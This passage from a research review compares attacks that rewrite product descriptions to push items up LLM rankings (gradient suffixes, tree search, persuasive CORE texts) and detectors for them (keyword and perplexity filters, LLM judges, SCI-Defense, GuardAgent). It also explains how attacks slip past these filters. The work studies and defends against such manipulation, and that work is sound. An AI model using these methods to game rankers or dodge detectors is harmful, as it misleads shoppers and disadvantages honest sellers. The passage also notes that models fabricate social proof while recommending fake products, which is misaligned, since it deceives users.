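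Its lead over Content Improvement is smaller, at 0.054, and less certain, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.096. The test found no clear difference between StealthRank and RAF. Nimase and colleagues compared 24 variants of the methods in pairs, and 160 of the 276 pairs differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The score for STS isn't directly comparable with the others, because the released code produced valid sequences only for STSData. The average therefore covers just 30 products, and no method worked well on those; the strongest gained 0.063. STS moved none of the 30 to first place.

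### Why the weights did not help

The gradient methods searched for their text on the same Llama-3.1-8B that later ranked the products, which should have given them an advantage, but they used different prompts from the benchmark's. Under RAF's prompt, the model must begin its answer with a JSON list, while under the benchmark's it must give a plain numbered list with one product name on each line. For these methods, the test therefore measures how well their text transfers to a different prompt.

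A gradient search lowers a loss that depends on the exact prompt and on the opening words of the answer. For example, RAF might find tokens that make the target's name very likely to follow the opening bracket of a JSON list. Under the benchmark's prompt, the model never writes that bracket, so different tokens come before the first name. A claim that a blender outperforms its rivals may transfer better to this prompt, because it is relevant to the choice however the request is worded.

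RAF gained about two places over its control texts in its own tests on this model, but only about a quarter of a place over the unedited descriptions in the benchmark, which used the same model with a different prompt. Xing and colleagues also found that RAF's texts transferred well to three other small models, so changing the model alone doesn't seem to make them ineffective.

Another mismatch made little difference. StealthRank's released code wraps the conversation in Llama-2's formatting even when the model is Llama-3.1. When Nimase and colleagues ran the method both ways, texts optimised with the wrong formatting gained 0.05 on average, and those with the correct formatting gained 0.031.

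The gradient methods might perform better if they searched under the deployed prompt, but the benchmark does not test this. Tree search had that advantage because it scored every draft under the benchmark's own prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between tree search and RAF therefore reflects access to the prompt as well as the quality of the search. The ordinary rewrites did not have this access, yet six of the ten gained more than any gradient method. Content Improvement beat StealthRank by 0.094, with an interval from 0.061 to 0.130.

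How much the reply matters in practice depends on whether a seller can learn the prompt. Platforms keep their prompts secret, but *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can infer a substitute. The attack targets a recommender that predicts a user's next item from their history. The attacker collects examples of histories and next items, and an LLM proposes instructions that could have produced them. The attacker tests each proposal on a stand-in model and scores it by how well the output matches the observed next items. The LLM then combines the two best proposals and makes random changes to other good ones, and the cycle repeats until the best score stops rising. The attacker also trains the stand-in model on answers from a limited number of queries to the real system.

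This procedure finds an instruction that leads to recommendations similar to the original's, though its wording may differ. That may be enough for the attack by Zhao and colleagues, which rewrites item text in readable language and adds fake users. A GCG sequence can stop working when a single token changes, so an approximate prompt might not help GCG much.

In a separate test by Yin and colleagues, the methods came out in much the same order. For products that their reranker, Qwen3-8B, had ranked tenth before the edit, text from STS, StealthRank and RAF raised the average rank only to between 9.2 and 9.4, while tree search raised it to 4.6. Here too, the gradient attacks were optimised on the reranker's own weights but tested with a prompt they had not been optimised for.

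### The same texts under two evaluation scripts

StealthRank's results in the two versions of the benchmark show how much a score can depend on the evaluation procedure. In the May version, its average NRG was 0.25. Nimase and colleagues later scored the same texts on the same Llama model with a new script, which gives every method the same prompt and takes each product's median rank over the ten orders. The average fell by four-fifths, to 0.05, and the score on STSData fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

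The figures for rewriting also fell. In the May version, rewriting in an authoritative tone gained 0.83 on C-SEO Bench, where the rewritten text contained no banned keywords and had lower perplexity than the original. Its conclusion was that harmless-looking rewrites were the pressing threat. But the 0.83 was an average over only six targets, one for each domain, so it could easily have been far off. With all 60 items as targets, the gain was 0.09 in the October revision. The revised instructions also leave out a request for guarantee-style claims, which may have made the rewrites milder.

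These changes help explain why success rates from different papers are hard to reconcile. Changing the evaluation script shifted StealthRank's result by 0.20, which is more than tree search, the strongest method, gained in the revised test.

### How the result depends on the ranker

Nimase and colleagues repeated the test on three more LLM rankers and one cross-encoder. A cross-encoder takes the query and a single item as input, without the rival items, and outputs a relevance score. The table gives the mean NRG for the six rewrites that worked.

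| Rewrite | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Improvement | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Quotations | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| Citations | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Statistics | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

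All six helped on all four LLMs, and Mistral-7B was the easiest to influence. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts but generally responded to them less than the other rankers did, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own writing. The texts that tree search found on Llama-3.1-8B also transferred well, gaining 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.187 on Mistral-7B, with the same ranking prompt throughout.

The edits that work best on the cross-encoder differ from those that work best on the LLMs. LLM Guidance was the weakest of the six methods on Llama but by far the strongest on the cross-encoder, where adding quotations lowered the product's rank. One likely reason is that the summary describes the item plainly, which makes it a closer match for a short query, while a quotation adds words that have little to do with the query. Many search systems use a cross-encoder to shorten the list before an LLM reads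 it, so a seller who adds quotations to improve the product's rank with the LLM could lose its place on that list.

All of these rankers are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The methods produced smaller gains on GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model among them, so the results in the other columns may not apply to current shopping assistants.

### Keyword lists and perplexity filters

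The simplest way for a platform to look for manipulation in the text is to filter for forbidden words. The benchmark's list has 24 words, including "best", "top" and "must", and 54 phrases such as "top rated". One match flags a description.

The list also catches honest text. Averaged over the five datasets, 5.6% of the original descriptions contained a listed word or phrase. The share was zero in STSData and 20% in C-SEO Bench, because news, debate and web pages use words such as "first" for ordinary reasons.

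Perplexity filters come from research on chatbots. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG on Vicuna-7B to produce more than 1,400 prompts with optimised endings and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, but some non-adversarial prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. High scores were common among very short prompts and those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

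To reduce these errors, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, since an optimised ending makes a prompt long and most benign prompts with extreme perplexity are short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. It missed all 23 prompts that people had written by hand to get past a chatbot's restrictions, because their perplexity was normal.

A long description can still dilute a garbled phrase's effect on the overall perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that scores the text in short pieces and flags it if any piece exceeds the limit. For example, if two very unlikely tokens raise the perplexity of a 100-token description from 3.2 to about 3.6, they would raise the perplexity of the ten-token piece containing them to about 13.

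In tests by Jain and colleagues, both the plain perplexity filter and the version that checks text in pieces caught nearly every GCG attack. However, the filters also flagged an average of 6% and 9% of ordinary requests, respectively, and the second flagged 16% with one of the five models used to compute perplexity. The researchers considered losing one ordinary request in ten unacceptable and suggested using perplexity to select texts for further checks.

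They also tried to evade the filters by adding perplexity to the loss. With enough weight on perplexity, the strings almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the filter that checks text in pieces. At that weight, the attack worked no better than a request with no optimised ending. StealthRank and RAF later produced more fluent text with other search methods.

The next table gives the benchmark results for these two signals. A perplexity ratio above 1 means that the edit made the description less predictable to Vicuna-7B. The STS figures cover STSData only.

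| Method | Texts with a listed word | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| STS | 3% | 8.97 |
| StealthRank | 54% | 4.32 |
| RAF | 21% | 1.55 |
| Zero-shot snippet | 38% | 0.69 |
| Tree search | 44% | 0.77 |
| Content Improvement | 74% | 0.43 |
| Quotations | 40% | 0.70 |
| Citations | 42% | 0.84 |
| Statistics | 19% | 0.83 |
| Authoritative tone | 31% | 0.86 |
| LLM Guidance | 39% | 0.36 |

Only the gradient methods raised perplexity in this test, and they hardly changed the ranking. One of them, RAF, had a perplexity ratio of 2.49 on LLM Rank Optimizer but 0.99 on RewriteToRank, where a perplexity filter would miss it. Tree search and the six rewrites did change the ranking, but their edits were written by an LLM, and such text tends to have low perplexity under other language models. A filter that flags high perplexity would therefore be less likely to flag a product after these edits than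 before.

The published edits for a Tefal blender fit these figures. StealthRank's text is broken English that ends in a fragment of an instruction to promote the blender. RAF's text names a product from Breville, a competitor. The tree search text reads like an ordinary advertisement. It says the product has ten years of culinary expertise behind it, which the original did not mention, and that the blender is better than two named rivals.

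The keyword list showed the opposite pattern, almost never flagging STS but flagging most Content Improvement texts. The tree search instructions told the attacking LLM to avoid several of the listed words, but 44% of the final texts still contained a listed word or phrase. An attacker could easily check drafts against the same list and discard those it flags.

### Asking a language model to judge

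The third detector in the benchmark is an LLM judge. It reads one description, without the original or the competing products, and answers yes or no to whether the text is manipulative toward a ranking system. Its instructions mention appeals to the AI, garbled tokens and promotional claims that don't inform a buyer. Nimase and colleagues use the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as a score from 0 to 1.

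Flagging texts by their score requires a threshold. AUROC measures how well the scores separate manipulated texts from honest ones without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random manipulated text scores higher than a random honest one. Suppose three honest texts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three manipulated ones score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The manipulated text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. But a threshold high enough to flag none of the honest texts would flag only two of the three manipulated ones.

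A platform has to pick a threshold, so the benchmark also fixes the false positive rate (FPR) and counts what the judge catches. In the main comparison, the judge may flag at most 6% of the original descriptions, close to the keyword list's 5.6%. The residual gain then shows how much promotion survives:

$$\text{residual gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{NRG}_i\,(1 - f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the judge flags edit $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A flagged edit contributes no gain to the average, because a platform that restores the original description cancels the gain. As with NRG, the benchmark computes this average for each dataset and then averages the results across the five datasets. If five of ten edits gain 0.2 and the other five gain nothing, the average gain is 0.10. If the judge flags three of the edits that gain nothing, the average stays at 0.10. If it instead flags three of the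 edits that gain 0.2, the average falls to 0.04, although the number of flagged edits is the same.

| Rewrite | Judge's AUROC | Gain with no filter | Residual gain at 6% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Statistics | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.021 |
| Citations | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Content Improvement | 0.91 | 0.125 | 0.108 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.83 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.72 | 0.083 | 0.078 |

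The judge was good at detecting added quotations, statistics and citations. GPT-4o-mini probably invented many of them, since it had only the description to work from. A quotation from an unnamed expert also looks out of place in a product listing. The judge did no better than guessing on rewrites for fluency and simple language (AUROC 0.47), but those rewrites also had almost no effect on rank.

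### A high AUROC with most of the gain left

Citations and Content Improvement have nearly the same AUROC, but the judge removed about 70% of the gain from citations and only 14% of the gain from Content Improvement. At the 6% setting, it flagged 31% of the Content Improvement texts.

A judge with an AUROC of 0.91 would normally detect more manipulated texts than this. If the scores of honest and manipulated texts followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 63% of the manipulated texts at an FPR of 6%. Much of the shortfall probably comes from differences between the datasets. Nimase and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each dataset and average the results, but they apply a single threshold to all five.

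Suppose that in one catalogue honest texts score between 0.01 and 0.05 and manipulated ones between 0.10 and 0.30, and that in another the ranges are 0.30 to 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.90. The AUROC is a perfect 1 in each catalogue. A single threshold of 0.55 flags no honest text in either, but it misses every manipulated text in the first.

Something similar seems to happen with Ragroll, where the judge gives honest descriptions low scores. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate across the datasets flags none of Ragroll's 399 originals, so a rewritten description can score higher than all of them and still fall below the threshold. Content Improvement also gains more on Ragroll (0.25) than on any other dataset, so missing it there matters more.

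The judge also tended to flag the less successful edits. If it had flagged 31% of the texts regardless of their gain, the residual gain would have been about 0.086. It was 0.108, which implies that the flagged texts had gained about 0.055 on average and those that passed about 0.157. The share of products that reached first place shows the same pattern. Content Improvement moved 22% of its targets to first place, and 20.7% of all targets both reached first place and had edits that passed the judge.

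*GEO-Flag* (2026), a study of detectors for web pages written to influence AI search, found that detectors with strong overall scores can still have substantial weaknesses against particular methods.

### Combining the filters

The keyword list and the judge catch different texts, so it makes sense to use both. On Content Improvement, the crude keyword list does much better than the judge, flagging 74% of the texts at about the same false positive rate. Nimase and colleagues combined the two by flagging a description if either did, and set the judge's threshold so that the pair flagged at most 10% of honest descriptions.

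The combination reduced the residual gain of Content Improvement from 0.108 to 0.015, with a confidence interval that includes zero. It also reduced the residual gain of the authoritative tone from 0.078 to 0.043 and that of LLM Guidance from 0.075 to 0.046. It made no real difference for added statistics (0.021 against 0.022). The word list accounts for more than half of the permitted false positives, so the judge can flag fewer texts that contain no listed word.

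These figures are for a seller who doesn't react. Much of the improvement against Content Improvement comes from a fixed list of words, and a seller could ask for the same rewrite without them. That version might rank lower, since some of those words may help the product, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

### What changes with the attacking model

The LLM that writes the text affects detection more than it affects rank. Nimase and colleagues ran tree search with two attacking models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and measured gains of 0.179 and 0.177. After the judge removed what it flagged, the gain fell to 0.074 for Llama's texts and 0.136 for Qwen's. The judge thus removed more than half of the gain from Llama's texts but less than a quarter of the gain from Qwen's, so a platform that tested it only on Llama's texts would overestimate its effect on Qwen's. Adding the keyword list reduced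 the remaining gains to 0.054 for Llama and 0.081 for Qwen.

For the zero-shot snippet, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was clearly too weak, with a gain of 0.017, while the larger models all had gains close to 0.05. GPT-4o-mini did no better than Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can run without paying a provider. LLM Guidance was more sensitive to the choice of model. Its gain fell from 0.079 with GPT-4o-mini doing the rewriting to 0.032 with Qwen2.5-14B, and on the Qwen ranker it slightly lowered the target's rank.

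### A threshold from one catalogue used on another

A platform that sells many kinds of goods would probably set its threshold on a sample and apply it to all its goods. The next table compares three ways of setting the judge's threshold, each meant to flag 5% of honest descriptions, and shows how many are flagged in practice.

| Basis for the threshold | Average of the five datasets | Ragroll | STSData |
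|---|---|---|---|
| All 729 descriptions together | 10.8% | 0.3% | 36.7% |
| All five datasets with equal weight | 4.8% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| The four other datasets | 10.4% | 0.0% | 43.3% |

In the first row, Ragroll supplies more than half of the descriptions, so its low scores pull the threshold down. Overall, 5% of the original descriptions exceed the threshold, but more than a third of STSData's do. The last row is closest to what happens when a platform adds a new catalogue, because Nimase and colleagues set the threshold on four datasets and applied it to the fifth. When the fifth was STSData, the threshold flagged 13 of the 30 original descriptions.

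STSData is small, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the gap between 0% and 43% is too wide for sample size to explain. No method gained more than 0.063 on this dataset, so the judge was most likely to flag honest descriptions where manipulation had the least effect. Setting a separate threshold for each catalogue would avoid many of these false positives, but the platform would need a sample of descriptions from each catalogue that it already knows are honest.

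## Detectors, their errors and their cost to honest sellers

Three of CORE's developers also helped build a detector for it, *SCI-Defense*, first released in May 2026 and revised that October. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe that CORE's texts are more argumentative than ordinary listings, which are mostly descriptive, so the detector looks for forceful persuasion. In their main example, the added text describes a customer who tried several engine hoses, found fault with named rivals and settled on the promoted one. Adding it moved the hose from tenth place to first. Neither a perplexity filter nor a search for instructions would catch this text, because it is fluent and contains no command.

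### How SCI-Defense decides

An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads each candidate's full description and the names of the other candidates. It scores the text from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices that appear in research on advertising, propaganda and deception. Its instructions include an ordinary and a manipulative use of each device.

| Device | Should score low | Should score high |
|---|---|---|
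| Authority | One certification, plainly stated | A pile of certifications and endorsements |
| Social proof | A rating and a number of reviews | Claims that everyone is switching |
| Scarcity and urgency | A delivery time | Pressure to buy before stock runs out |
| Comparative claims | A neutral comparison of specifications | Attacks on a named or implied rival |
| Guided narrative | A description of features | Step-by-step reasoning towards choosing the product |

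The total score, $S$, is the larger of two numbers. One is the weighted sum of the five scores. The other depends only on the highest of them, $m$:

$$b(m) = \begin{cases} 0.6\,m + 0.11 & \text{if } m \geq 0.65\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Authority has a weight of 0.25, urgency 0.15 and the others 0.20 each. The system flags a text if $S$ is at least 0.55. The hose text scored 0.9 for guided narrative, 0.8 for comparative claims and 0 for the rest. The weighted sum is only 0.34, but $b(0.9)$ is 0.65, so the system flagged it.

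The judge scores each device in steps of 0.1. If the highest score is 0.7, $b(m)$ is 0.53, just under the threshold, and a highest score of 0.8 raises it to 0.59. The system therefore flags a text when at least one device scores 0.8 or more, which was true of 92.9% of the CORE texts and 0.89% of the unaltered ones.

Two checks that need less computation run alongside the judge. One flags a text if any ten-token piece has a perplexity above 20,000. The other compares a product's text with the rest of the list, looking for an unusual density of query words, numbers and listed uses, an unusually close match to the query, and boasts that contradict the product's rating. The judge or either check can flag a product on its own. After the ranker orders the list as usual, the system moves flagged products to the bottom and records the reason so that sellers can appeal.

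### Results on CORE's texts

Yu and colleagues generated new CORE texts for products in six of ProductBench's Amazon categories and for web passages on six subjects. The target was again the last of the candidates, of which there were usually ten. They set the thresholds on a fifth of the queries and tested on the other 576, with one reasoning text and one review text per query.

The attack was weaker than in its original tests. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts and ranked the lists, the target came first in 32.8% of cases with reasoning and 55.6% with reviews. Jin and colleagues had reported about 80% on four larger models. The new tests also included web passages, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. The new baseline is also more believable. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini put the last Amazon product in the top three for 7.1% of queries, whereas the original study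 reported 0% for every model and category.

The table shows recall, the share of attacks that the detector caught. A promotion is successful if it moved the target from a lower rank into the top three.

| | Reasoning | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all attacks | 89.6% | 96.2% |
| Recall, Amazon products | 97.5% | 100% |
| Recall, web passages | 50.0% | 77.1% |
| Successful promotions blocked | 160 of 177 | 289 of 290 |

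SCI-Defense blocked 449 of 467 successful promotions and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 unaltered texts. Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.45 raised recall to 95.8% and 97.7%, but also roughly doubled the false positive rate, to 2.5%.

Recall was worse on web passages because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch. The attacks the system missed averaged 0.17 for comparative claims, compared with 0.69 for CORE texts as a whole. The web results are also less certain because they cover only 96 queries, and the target was already in the top three for most of them, which left just 30 successful promotions.

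These results don't show how well the detector would do against an attack it was not built around. Yu and colleagues cite CORE as one of their sources for the comparative and narrative devices, and the detector's recall on CORE depends almost entirely on its scores for those two. Without the narrative score, recall falls to 58.7% for reasoning and 40.1% for reviews. Removing the score for authority, social proof or urgency leaves recall unchanged.

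GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, and a model may easily recognise its own writing. When Yu and colleagues rescored 720 texts with GPT-4o as the judge, the two models agreed on 98.9% of the decisions, but both come from OpenAI. The team also changed the design after an early run on the test data. It dropped a measure of similarity between candidates, which had limited blocked promotions to 348. They disclose this change, and the separate validation data also supported it.

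The team has commercial ties as well. Its members' affiliations include Amazon and the GEO platform TopCited.ai, which now runs SCI-Defense in production.

### Persuasion or length

A much simpler detector, which flagged every text longer than 3,437 characters, did almost as well. It caught 87.2% of reasoning attacks and 80.2% of review attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. This works because CORE produces long descriptions, with a median of 4,444 characters compared with 1,240 for unaltered ones.

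Yu and colleagues ran two tests to find out whether the judge was responding only to length. They first compared attacked and unaltered texts of similar length. At both ends of the range where the two groups' lengths overlap, the length detector's AUROC was 0.55 to 0.58, close to guessing, and the judge's was 0.93 to 0.95. They then shortened the attacked descriptions to an ordinary length in three ways. Length became useless as a signal, but SCI-Defense still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96, so the judge measures something other than length.

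SCI-Defense, though, failed as a practical filter against the shortened attacks. These were much weaker than the full versions, reaching the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases instead of 51%, but that is still more than twice the 7.1% of Amazon targets that reach it without an attack. Of the 197 shortened attacks that succeeded, SCI-Defense blocked 25 at its normal threshold and 88 at the lower one. Even for the version with an AUROC of 0.96, it blocked only 7 of 59. The attacks that got through had kept about a third of the added argument, and their average score was 0.28. A seller who keeps the text to a normal length loses most of the gain in ranking, but keeps some of it with little risk of being blocked.

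### Changing every listing instead

A platform can also weaken manipulation without deciding who is responsible. Before ranking products, it can cut every description to a fixed length or have an LLM paraphrase it in neutral language. Yu and colleagues compared both methods with SCI-Defense on 240 attacks, of which 105 had succeeded. They truncated descriptions to the first 500 characters.

| | Paraphrasing | Truncation | SCI-Defense |
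|---|---|---|---|
| Successful promotions blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Attacked products still in the top three | 7.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Honest listings altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest products pushed out of the top three | 43 of 1,078 | 48 of 1,078 | 6 of 1,078 |
| LLM calls per list of ten | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Truncation probably did so well because CORE adds its text after the original description. Truncation would remove less of the argument if a seller put it first.

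Yu and colleagues report that paraphrasing displaced 4.0% of all 1,078 honest products from the top three, truncation 4.5% and SCI-Defense 0.6%. These figures understate the risk to products that ranked well, because most of the honest products were never in the top three. The 120 lists tested had only 360 top-three places, so paraphrasing displaced at least 12% of the honest products that held one, truncation at least 13% and SCI-Defense at least 1.7%.

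It is less clear whether shoppers lost anything, because each product that left the top three made room for another and nobody measured which order suited shoppers better. Sellers' losses also differ by method. Paraphrasing affected many sellers slightly, changing the rank of honest products by an average of 0.68 places. A false flag from SCI-Defense affects few sellers, but sends each one to the bottom of the list.

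Paraphrasing or truncating every listing blocked more of the milder manipulations than SCI-Defense did, but it also demoted legitimate rewrites. Yu and colleagues applied the nine rewriting methods from the original study of generative engine optimisation. They classed five as manipulation, such as adding statistics or keywords, and four as legitimate changes of style. Of 51 successful promotions by manipulation, paraphrasing blocked 35, truncation 30 and SCI-Defense 10. Of 44 style rewrites that had reached the top three, paraphrasing pushed out 30, truncation 25 and SCI-Defense none. Paraphrasing removes any advantage that comes from wording, which is a drawback only if better writing should help a product to rank.

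### What the judge misses

The next table covers the five manipulative rewrites, with 480 texts each, and six kinds of text that GPT-4o-mini wrote to be added to the end of a description, with 120 texts each.

| Edit | Recall | Successful promotions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Invented certifications and endorsements | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Invented ratings and popularity | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Added quotations | 69.8% | 9 of 10 |
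| Inflated specifications | 30.8% | 3 of 5 |
| Mild mixture of several devices | 25.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Block of repeated query terms | 25.0% | 3 of 14 |
| Added citations | 12.7% | 1 of 10 |
| Added statistics | 2.7% | 0 of 11 |
| Confident tone | 2.1% | 0 of 12 |
| Keywords worked into the description | 1.9% | 0 of 8 |
| Long list of uses | 0.8% | 0 of 6 |

In total, SCI-Defense blocked 25 of 91 successful promotions. These edits were far less effective than CORE. The rewrites put the target in the top three for 7% to 9% of queries, hardly more than the 7.1% without an edit. But the detector also missed the more effective edits. The block of query terms promoted more products than any other appended text, and SCI-Defense missed 11 of its 14 successes.

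The judge's instructions explain most of the misses. They define authority in terms of endorsements and certifications, so a seller who calls a product "unequivocally" compatible with a car barely raises the score. A long list of possible users and vehicles contains none of the five devices. The relevance check was meant to catch such lists, but its threshold was so strict that it caught none. Yu and colleagues did not change the check because any fix would have relied on what they had learned from the test data.

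SCI-Defense also did poorly on StealthRank. Its judge flagged none of the 1,776 texts that Tang and colleagues released, and its perplexity check caught only 22%. But the judge in the benchmark by Nimase and colleagues flagged every StealthRank text it was given.

Much of this contradiction comes from the judges' different instructions. The benchmark's judge had instructions to look for garbled tokens and appeals to an AI system, which describes StealthRank's broken English well. The SCI-Defense judge looked for persuasion, which garbled sentences contain little of. The texts also differed. Nimase and colleagues ran StealthRank on their own set of products, while Yu and colleagues used released texts from six models and lacked suitable hardware to generate more.

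The thresholds also differed. Nimase and colleagues set theirs using the catalogues they were testing and let the judge flag 6% of the original descriptions. Yu and colleagues reused a perplexity limit of 20,000, which they had chosen using Amazon listings, web passages and fluent attacks. On StealthRank's catalogue, that limit flagged 0.23% of honest descriptions. A limit of about 8,757 would have flagged 1% of them and caught between 23% and 63% of the attacks, depending on the source model.

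### A detector that revises its own rules

The detector in *GuardAgent*, released in November 2026, learns from labelled examples instead of using a fixed list of devices. It protects recommenders that predict what each user will like, and it works as follows:

1. An LLM receives an honest text, a manipulated text and a set of written rules. It picks the one it thinks is manipulated and explains why.
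2. The system compares the answer with the correct one and stores any mistake.
3. After three mistakes, an LLM looks for signs that the rules missed and for ordinary marketing language that caused false alarms. It then revises the rules, preferably by refining existing ones.
4. To check a new text, an LLM receives the final rules and the three most similar labelled examples. It answers yes or no and gives its reasons.

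GPT-3.5-turbo made the choices in step 1, and GPT-5 revised the rules and checked the new texts. The tests used musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. Six attacks altered the items' titles with typos, extra punctuation, replacement words (two methods), added praise or a complete rewrite. The study kept only attacks that had increased an item's exposure.

| Detector | Amazon: recall | Amazon: FPR | Yelp: recall | Yelp: FPR |
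|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with instructions only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| LLM with fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| LLM with random examples | 69% | 5% | 54% | 2% |
| LLM with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on the task | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

Most of the improvement over plain instructions came from showing the LLM similar examples. The revised rules added nine points of recall on Amazon and three on Yelp, and reduced false positives. Word replacement was the hardest attack to detect, especially on Yelp, where business names vary so much that odd words are common.

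GuardAgent also caught every text from DrunkAgent, an attack absent from its training, with almost no false positives. This is limited evidence that it can adapt to new attacks, because the published DrunkAgent example is an undisguised prompt injection full of exclamation marks, which the rules about odd punctuation and promotional claims already cover. A subtler new attack would be a harder test. Training also requires correctly labelled texts, which a platform facing a new kind of manipulation may not have.

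### What a low false positive rate means in a large catalogue

Both detectors have low false positive rates, but honest listings probably far outnumber manipulated ones. If a share $\pi$ of listings is manipulated, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a catalogue of a million listings contains 1,000 manipulated ones. SCI-Defense's average recall on CORE was about 93%, so it would flag about 930 of the manipulated listings. It would also flag 1.2% of the 999,000 honest listings, or about 12,000.

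| Detector and test | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Defense on CORE | 930 | about 12,000 | 7% |
| GuardAgent on Amazon | 880 | about 30,000 | 3% |
| GuardAgent on Yelp | 680 | about 10,000 | 6% |

*GuardAgent* reports precision of 97% on Amazon and 99% on Yelp, but its samples were balanced between honest and manipulated texts. Nobody has measured how common ranking manipulation is, so the figure of 1,000 manipulated listings in a million is an assumption. With SCI-Defense's error rates, half of the flags would be correct if about 1.3% of listings were manipulated. At 1,000 in a million, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

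A platform could increase the share of flags that are correct by checking fewer listings, for example only products that rose suddenly in the rankings after someone edited their descriptions. If 2% of those were manipulated, about 61% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. This approach would miss sellers whose descriptions had been manipulative from the start.

Shoppers would notice false flags too. If errors were spread evenly, about 11% of lists of ten honest products would contain at least one wrongly demoted product. In practice the errors would fall repeatedly on the same sellers, because the judge gives a text almost the same score each time. Small changes to the judge's instructions have a larger effect. Yu and colleagues scored 180 texts about car products five times with reworded instructions, and the decision stayed the same for only 71.7% of them. An honest seller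 could lose most of a product's visibility because of the wording of the judge's prompt.

Honest sellers who mention certifications seem especially likely to be wrongly flagged. Removing the authority score cut the false positive rate from 1.2% to 0.5%, which would mean about 7,000 fewer false flags per million honest listings. But the platform would then probably miss many invented endorsements, all of which the judge now detects.

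Both teams recommend human review. If each flag took three minutes to check, the SCI-Defense example would require about 650 hours, and the reviewers would make mistakes too. Human judges in Jin and colleagues' study seldom flagged unaltered texts, and flagged CORE's reviews only slightly more often. Reviewers who relied on the same impressions would clear most honest sellers but also most manipulative ones. They would do better if they could see the reason for the flag and check the claims.

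Some flags counted as false may be correct. Yu and colleagues count every unaltered Amazon listing as honest, but sellers wrote those listings to sell products, and nobody checked them for invented endorsements.

### Is detection inherently hard?

Detectors' errors might be temporary, or they might follow from the nature of the problem. The argument that they are permanent has three premises. Honest sellers also try to persuade, so persuasion doesn't distinguish them from manipulators. A false claim can look exactly like a true one, so a detector can't tell them apart by style. Sellers who know about a detector will change their texts until the texts pass.

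The premise about persuasion is true, but fewer than one in a hundred unaltered texts used any device as forcefully as nearly all the CORE texts did. Nimase and colleagues found that none of their 15 methods both gained at least 0.05 NRG and kept their judge's AUROC below 0.70. Effective edits therefore left some trace in that test, although part of that trace may be the style of the LLM that wrote them.

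SCI-Defense flagged mild edits at similar rates, catching 2.1% of rewrites in a confident tone and 1.7% of the style rewrites it was supposed to leave alone. Whether treating them alike is correct or a failure depends on the definition of manipulation, so better software alone can't settle what the detector should do with these texts.

Luo and Chen made their false pages by changing only the product's name, so a detector that reads only style cannot tell them from the real ones. In their tests, models that reasoned before answering were no safer, and they often made up social proof to justify recommending the fake product. Models were easier to fool in categories where they had no stable knowledge of the real products, which suggests that outside knowledge helps more than closer reading.

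SCI-Defense's success with invented endorsements is consistent with this. Yu and colleagues did not design the judge to assess whether claims are true, and it has nothing to check them against. A description with five genuine certifications could therefore trigger the same flag as one with five invented ones.

A platform can check more than style, however. It can compare specifications with the manufacturer's data, check whether a supposed customer bought the product, and look at earlier versions of a description. Yu and colleagues propose adding a second check that would compare claims with the query and the catalogue. It would work for a battery's capacity but not for a claim that a chair is comfortable. Some rules can be enforced without checking whether a claim is true. Amazon bans all testimonials from product descriptions, so enforcing that rule only requires recognising testimonials,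 which CORE's review texts imitate.

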